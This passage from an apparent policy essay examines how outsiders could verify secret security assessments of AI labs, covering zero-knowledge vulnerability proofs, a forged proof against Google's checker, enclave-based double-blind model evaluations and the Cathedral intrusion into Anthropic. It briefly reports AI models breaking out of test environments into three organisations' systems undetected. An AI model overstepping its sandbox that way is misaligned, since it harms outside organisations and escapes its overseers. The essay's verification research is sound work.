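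Setting a date for a new review helps sooner. Like the expiry date in an attestation letter, it supports the claim that the assessment is still current, and the agency can announce whether it completed the review on time without revealing anything secret.

Anthropic's ledger of software vulnerabilities shows how disclosure deadlines can slip. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found ten undisclosed flaws that had passed the company's stated 90-day window and 168 more that were about to. He also thought the policy gave conflicting guidance, because it combines the 90-day window with a 45-day wait after a repair, 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. Anthropic has good reason to be cautious, since it said in April 2026 that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. By November, software maintainers had patched 629 of the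 5,087 it had reported. A government agency that promised to publish an assessment by a set date would face the same conflict if the assessment described an unrepaired flaw. It could publish everything except the flaw on time and give the reason for the delay.

### Proving that a flaw exists

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In computing, the statement is usually that a certain program produced a certain output from a certain input. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that checking such a proof can take milliseconds even if the original computation took hours. If the proof system is sound, nobody can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

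The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran a programme called SIEVE that aimed to let a researcher prove to a software maker that a product had a flaw without handing over the details. The researcher represents the software as a circuit that outputs one if an attack works and zero if it doesn't, then proves that some secret input makes the output one. DARPA's programme manager told SC Media that the proof shows the researcher has such an input without revealing what it is.

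DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reported two early successes. The software company Galois took about eight minutes to prove that a graphics tool for the Game Boy Advance contained a known memory flaw. The security company Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock without its key, and kept the method secret. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues extended these proofs to larger programs, including an old version of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. They proved that this version contained Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from servers. In these demonstrations the software was public or available to both sides, and only the attack was secret.

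An agency could use such a proof to show that a firewall the developer relies on has a flaw, without revealing its technique. That would be evidence of the agency's competence and candour, since it would have demonstrated a real attack. It would still help thieves somewhat, because they would know which product to search for flaws.

#### Why "no flaw" is much harder to prove

One working attack proves that a flaw exists, but proving that no flaw exists requires ruling out every possible attack. In principle, a developer could write a mathematical proof that its software is safe in some defined sense, then prove in zero knowledge that it has this proof. Galois listed that as a separate aim when it announced its SIEVE contract, and in 2021 DARPA described proofs of a program's overall memory safety as something the team was still researching. According to Galois' *SIEVE*, by the time the company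 finished its work in 2024, it had worked with General Electric to verify specific properties of a hardware design without revealing the design.

Proving specific properties of a program falls far short of proving that the testers found no path to the weights, let alone that no path exists. A program can be free of memory errors and still have a default password. A laboratory's security also depends on guards, administrators and suppliers, and nobody can write a circuit that represents a bribed administrator. Even for software alone, readers would need to know that the laboratory runs the same program that the proof covers. Huawei's evaluators in Britain could not solve that problem for years.

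A valid proof can also mislead. In March 2026, Google researchers reported a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the encryption that protects many cryptocurrencies. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) withheld the design and offered a zero-knowledge proof that the researchers had it. A public program checked the secret design on about 9,000 random inputs and counted the resources the design used. The paper acknowledged that the wording of the statement being proved revealed two facts about the design.

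*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how, two weeks later, Trail of Bits forged a better result by exploiting bugs in Google's checking program. Its fake design used about six million of the most computationally demanding operations, but the program counted none, and the resulting proof passed Google's verification. The cryptography itself had worked. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. It found the bugs only because Google had published its checking program, so an agency that offered a zero-knowledge proof would need to publish its program as well.

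Zero-knowledge software is also difficult to check. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) found that efforts to mathematically verify it cover only selected parts.

### Double-blind evaluation

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) described a way to test a secret model with secret questions. Evaluators don't want to show their questions to developers, who might train the next model on them, and developers don't want to hand over their weights. The solution is a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed hash of the software it is running.

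The developer and the evaluator each check this hash against the software they expect. The developer then uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads its questions. Each approves the other's code, but parts of the code may stay hidden if they can use only operations that don't send data out. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The team tested Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had seen before, and on a second private set from Singapore's AI safety institute. The pilot worked, with some compromises. Google could not remove all its proprietary code from the software that ran the model, so the evaluators accepted some code they could not fully inspect. A Google service also verified the enclave's signature, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing. Staff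 of Google and of the evaluators helped write the paper, so it is a report by the participants.

The method applies to only a small part of a security review. It works for a model and a list of questions because both are files that fit inside one machine. Testers can't use an enclave to check whether an administrator would take a bribe or whether a lock can be picked, because those tests involve the laboratory's staff and buildings.

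Some parts of a review consist of comparing files. Suppose the agency has a secret list of traces that foreign hackers leave, such as fragments of code, and the developer has a year of confidential network logs. An enclave could search the logs for the traces and release only the number of matches. If the parties published the signed hash and the search program, outsiders could confirm that the number came from that program. This would support the claim that the result was relayed faithfully.

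The enclave would not show that the logs were genuine or complete, so the scope of the search would remain in doubt. A search using a short or outdated list of traces could also find no matches and give false reassurance. The developer could learn what was on the list by submitting many small files and seeing which ones matched, so the agency would need to limit the number of searches. An agency might also refuse to upload classified material, because an enclave protects secrets only if the chip's maker and the computer's owner don't work together to extract them.

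### Comparing an assessment with events

Outsiders can also compare an assessment with what happens afterwards. If the agency reports that the network would stop a criminal gang and a gang then gets in, readers have evidence that the agency did poor work or that its finding is out of date. This comparison requires a public record of each incident's date, the systems the attacker reached, and how long the developer took to notice.

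Even a full record would miss intrusions the victims never noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests that should have stayed in a closed environment. None of the three had detected the intrusion, according to The Deep View. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts.

Developers do not yet have a shared system for reporting such incidents. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Better sharing of incident information ranked second, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations.

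#### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's business systems. It did so under Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days without success, and that its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

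Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not accessed source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. In its report on the intrusion, Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

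Anthropic and Cathedral both have an interest in how the public sees the intrusion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post story, notes that three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for cybersecurity work. The same summary quotes Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, who studied Cathedral's findings, called them serious, and thought they revealed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers.

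The intrusion is some evidence against a claim that Anthropic's weights are secure, but it does not refute the claim. A developer can keep its weights on a separate network because it expects someone to get into its sales software eventually. Still, salary records and private messages could help a spy choose an employee to bribe or impersonate, and weak control over suppliers in one part of a company makes the same problem somewhat more likely in another. A reader who thought such an intrusion was twice as likely at a developer without SL4 protection as at one with it should lower their confidence in an SL4 claim from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

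Cathedral did not reach the weights, but this is only slight evidence that they are safe, because the published accounts do not show that it tried. Anthropic's statement that nobody accessed them also depends on its own monitoring, which Anthropic says flagged only some of the activity.

Outsiders learned most of this because a newspaper obtained a draft of Cathedral's report. In early December, Anthropic's *Security* page had no post about the intrusion. A public incident record would have to include cases like this one, which embarrass a developer without exposing its weights.

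After an event like this, outsiders can ask whether the assessors in any earlier secret assessment of the same company examined its outside business software, and what they concluded. If the assessors had committed to each paragraph of their report separately, they could release the one on suppliers once the suppliers had fixed the flaws, and anyone could check that it predated the news.
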